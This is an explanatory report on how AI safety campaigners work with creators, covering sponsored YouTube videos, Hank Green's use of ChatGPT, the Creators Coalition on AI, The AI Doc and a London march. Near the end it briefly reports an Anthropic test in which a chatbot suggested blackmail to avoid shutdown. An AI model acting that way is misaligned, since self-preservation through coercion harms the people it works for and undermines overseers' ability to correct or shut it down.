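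Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he said many of them risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt the industry. Some advocates also depend on the companies for material. At the fellowship's closing event, speakers advised video creators to look for ideas in research papers, including those by companies they hope to see regulated. Bender and Hanna complained about roughly this reliance on company material, although a company's paper about its own model's failures may still be accurate.

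Green replied to The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants to expose viewers to a variety of opinions. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, Bernie Sanders and one of the book's authors. On whether AI would kill everyone, he wrote, "Me, personally, I dunno", and said he leaned towards thinking the idea "silly".

The host of ControlAI's most popular sponsored video doubts ControlAI's central claim. He may still think that AI is hard to control and that people should know this, and a presenter can honestly explain a view he doesn't share. But when a favourite science teacher introduces a danger, viewers will probably assume that he believes in it.

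### Green's own use of ChatGPT

On 29 July 2026 Green released a video about human language in which he said to a guest, "I appreciate the pushback." Chatbots often use this phrase, and some viewers decided that he was reading a script written by one. Green denied it, saying he had made the remark spontaneously (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m mortified’*). UTS nevertheless states as fact that he read AI phrasing from a script.

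Green did admit that he had used ChatGPT for research, which made the anger worse (Cobb, 2026, *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*). Within days he apologised on Reddit. He said he had relied on it too heavily because it quickly found papers he hadn't known about, and that his work had suffered because he no longer found his own way into a subject. He paused his personal channel and two daily word puzzles. He later published a policy limiting his use of AI, according to Axios' *The AI perception bubble*.

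In his apology, he made two of the creators' usual complaints, saying he was disturbed by how companies train their models and by the economic power they have gathered. But he also called himself "not a pure AI-hater" and told fans they might well disagree with him about whether anyone should use AI at all.

In Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*, the science presenter Joe Hanson said of an audience's trust, "It is our currency." Safety groups that sponsor a video are paying for some of that trust, and they risk the presenter losing it for reasons unrelated to them. In Green's case, four words started the trouble, and he could not prove that they were his own.

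The episode is weak evidence of what his audience thinks of extinction warnings, because fans were angry about his research methods and the ones who posted may not be typical of the millions who watch him. Unease about AI-made material extends well beyond his fans. Axios cites a survey in which half of American consumers preferred brands that keep generative AI out of their advertising and other public content. People who feel that way might welcome a warning about AI companies or distrust anyone who talks about AI's power, and an advocate who sponsors a science channel will reach both groups.

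### The Creators Coalition on AI

A group of Hollywood creators announced the Creators Coalition on AI in late 2025. Its founders include Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the writers David Goyer and Lynn Renee Maxcy. They had spent more than six months talking to Hollywood's unions, guilds, studios and agencies. In a conversation published by HitRecord, one founder said that too many discussions of AI in Hollywood were taking place in secret, and that the Coalition would give people with different views a place to talk.

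PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists the Coalition's four priorities in this order:

1. Transparency, consent and payment for data and creative work.
2. Protection of jobs, and planning for the transition.
3. Safeguards against misuse and deepfakes.
4. Keeping human authorship in the creative process.

None of the four priorities concerns an AI system that escapes human control. Consent and jobs come first, though the list may not be a ranking. The third item, on deepfakes and misuse, is the closest to wider safety, but deepfakes are a present harm and "misuse" means harm that people do with AI. Yet Kwan and Gordon-Levitt had both signed the superintelligence statement only a couple of months earlier. They evidently regard the two causes as separate, as Yudkowsky and Soares want their allies to do.

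The Coalition is also much friendlier to the technology than many of the creators it hopes to represent. In its founding statement, quoted in downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*, it says "This is not a full rejection of AI" and recognises the technology's "immense business potential". It blames "rapid, uncoordinated deployment by major AI companies" for devaluing creative work and eroding trust in what people see and hear. In HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt calls the technology "super exciting" and says the threat comes from the companies' unethical business practices. He hopes creators will have power if they combine public pressure with collective action, lawsuits and new laws.

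In its call to action, the Coalition says the real divide is between people who want to move fast and people who "want to do this right". This might appeal to safety advocates, who also complain about speed, but it implies that somebody already knows how to do it right. That is reasonable if "this" means paying writers and labelling films. However, many safety advocates don't think anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely, at any speed.

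Gordon-Levitt has since become blunter, though he has consistently blamed the companies rather than the technology. Dodds (2026), in *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’*, reports that he said at a dinner in September 2026 that AI companies should be shut down for the way they were operating. Ray (2026), in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*, reports that in October he warned that companies are training models "to hijack your intimacy" and urged people to worry about those who build AI.

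### *The AI Doc*

When Gordon-Levitt announced the Coalition, he said that Kwan had sparked it and had also produced a documentary about AI. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed the film, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026 and reached American cinemas two months later. Its trailer received 5.8 million views on YouTube.

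Roher was about to become a father, and in the film he asks what sort of world his child will live in. Fox News describes three parts, in which he hears first from people who predict disaster, then from optimists, and finally from the heads of AI companies. That order leaves no obvious place for people who think both the alarmists and the optimists exaggerate, but the film includes some of them. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* notes that Emily Bender and the journalist Karen Hao appear alongside Dario Amodei.

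Altman, the head of OpenAI, appears too. Silverstein, in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, describes an audience half laughing and half gasping when he says about parenthood, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." On this occasion he was promoting calm while the film-makers were frightened.

Most disappointed reviewers thought the film was too easy on the companies or didn't go deep enough. techyes' *The ai doc or how i became an apocaloptimist review* says that Roher and Tyrell got excellent access to executives and barely used it. It also says that supporters and opponents of generative AI both use hyperbole that sounds like "fantastical ad copy", which is close to the charge of criti-hype. FilmSpeak's review of *The AI Doc* begins with the "snake oil" of AI salesmen and AI companies' losses, and finds the film too shallow. A viewer on Rotten Tomatoes called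 it "a parade of tech CEOs" and regretted that it never explained how language models work. Complaints that the film is unfair to the companies are much harder to find.

Other people accepted the warning. Reed (2026), in *SXSW Review*, writes of "a high likelihood" that AI will end humanity, or at least humanity "as we know it", and blames "our tech overlords". The endings he lists range from extermination to the slow loss of critical thinking, so a reader could agree with him without expecting extinction. Another viewer on Rotten Tomatoes, however, thanked the film-makers for interviewing "the BIG guys in the industry" and concluded that there was nothing to fear.

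The same film left one viewer expecting the end of humanity and another reassured, though each may have already held that opinion before seeing it. Anyone using ticket sales to measure the audience for a safety message would have counted both.

### An essay that joins copyright to extinction

Nanci Nott's *Artists can help us fight AI's existential threats*, published on the Australian arts website ArtsHub in the spring of 2026, makes the case to artists more directly. The site's readers already knew about copyright because Australia's arts sector had recently won a campaign over it. Nott agrees that AI companies have stolen artists' work and eliminated some of their jobs, and adds that the companies are also aiming for superintelligence without adequate ethical safeguards.

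Nott asks artists to demand labels on AI-made work, rules on training, and updated copyright law. She recommends 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large risks, and Torchbearer, which offers tools for campaigning on AI safety. Most safety campaigns ask creators for a signature or an audience, but Nott also wants artists to use their own skills, for instance by writing songs about humanity's precarious position or plays in which a character without a body faces a moral dilemma.

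But the essay contains the contradiction between the two accounts of AI. Nott describes AI output as "an amalgamated replication of pre-existing material" when she discusses art, but her warnings about danger describe AI systems as "non-organic minds" that can reprogram themselves. She could reconcile the two by saying that a system may produce empty art and still be a formidable planner, which Chiang's view of art roughly allows. She doesn't, so a sceptical illustrator will probably agree with her about art and dismiss the warnings as hype.

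Some of her examples would encourage that reaction. She writes that AI "created bioweapons" in 2025, and that in February 2026 "an AI chatbot blew up an Iranian girls' school" for the US military. In the second example, she presents the software as the culprit and the people who ordered and carried out the attack as almost incidental. AI ethics critics have warned against this way of talking for years because it lets institutions avoid blame.

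### The London march

On Saturday 28 February 2026, campaigners marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. The main organisers were PauseAI UK, which wants a global pause in developing the most advanced AI, and Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses on AI's present harms. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded Pull the Plug with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

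Each group kept its own name, branding and demands, so they didn't need to agree on one set of slogans. PauseAI (2026) called on the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with the legal power to decide how AI is developed. The event's title also varied. PauseAI called it an "AI Safety March" on one of its sign-up pages, while another form, *March Against The Machines*, described how AI is changing the way people work, write and think.

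At each stop the host led chants that everyone could join. Outside Meta's office, she asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

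The marchers included three picture-book authors and illustrators who had come as a group. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", and told Transformer that AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". Another marcher, who had a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic but said his main worry was Bostrom's paperclip machine.

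Marchers on both sides complained that they had heard too much from the other. The blogger sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, heard "a lot of AI hype from speakers and organisers" and thought that warnings about superhuman AI made "the worst possible popular front". A marcher who does expect superintelligence to kill everyone felt that general speeches against big technology companies had drowned out the warning, and was reluctant to attend another joint protest. The organisers had avoided an argument about wording by keeping their demands separate, but marchers still had to listen to the other side's speeches.

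PauseAI's press release also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that, if companies build superintelligence, "most experts" put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50%. This claim would not help PauseAI with sceptics, because AI researchers in the 2023 survey mentioned earlier gave a median of 5%, though the question they answered didn't assume that anyone had built superintelligence.

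Estimates of the turnout vary widely. PauseAI counted more than 300 marchers, and Transformer gives about 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including a discussion in a church afterwards. The Spectator Australia's *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026), which is hostile to the marchers, counted 100 at the opening rally. A creative worker writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". About 300 is the most believable figure, since a journalist and one of the organisers both give it.

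### Views, turnout and changed minds

Apart from the march, these projects rely mainly on people the audience already knows, such as a science presenter or a film star. Most of the projects also attack AI companies, so the audience doesn't have to decide how powerful AI is. This is a sensible way to get people to listen, but it makes success hard to measure, because people may come to see the presenter or to express anger at Meta.

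The gap in ControlAI's figures, between 8,000 views and 1.8 million, reflects how much bigger Green's audience is than ControlAI's. SciShow had millions of subscribers before ControlAI paid it anything, and many of them would have watched an episode on another subject. To learn what the money bought, ControlAI would have to know how many viewers watched to the end, how many believed what they heard, and how many acted on it. It could start by counting the messages that politicians received from viewers who followed the link.

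Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Hardly anyone watched it. Then he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views, as he told the fellows in Berkeley. If he changed only the title, the extra views were due to the word "murder", since the argument was the same.

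The turnout figures have a similar problem. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. It also says that PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers to the February march. A reader pointed out that this leaves only about 150 people who came for PauseAI's cause, after earlier protests of roughly 20, 20 and 40. That is still growth, but half of the record crowd came through an alliance with people who were already protesting about something else.

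A proper test of the sponsored episode would resemble the headline experiments more than a count of views. Researchers could randomly assign SciShow viewers to watch either that episode or an ordinary one, then survey both groups about AI a month later. The survey should also cover present harms and trust in Green, because the episode could make viewers more worried about extinction but less trusting of him.
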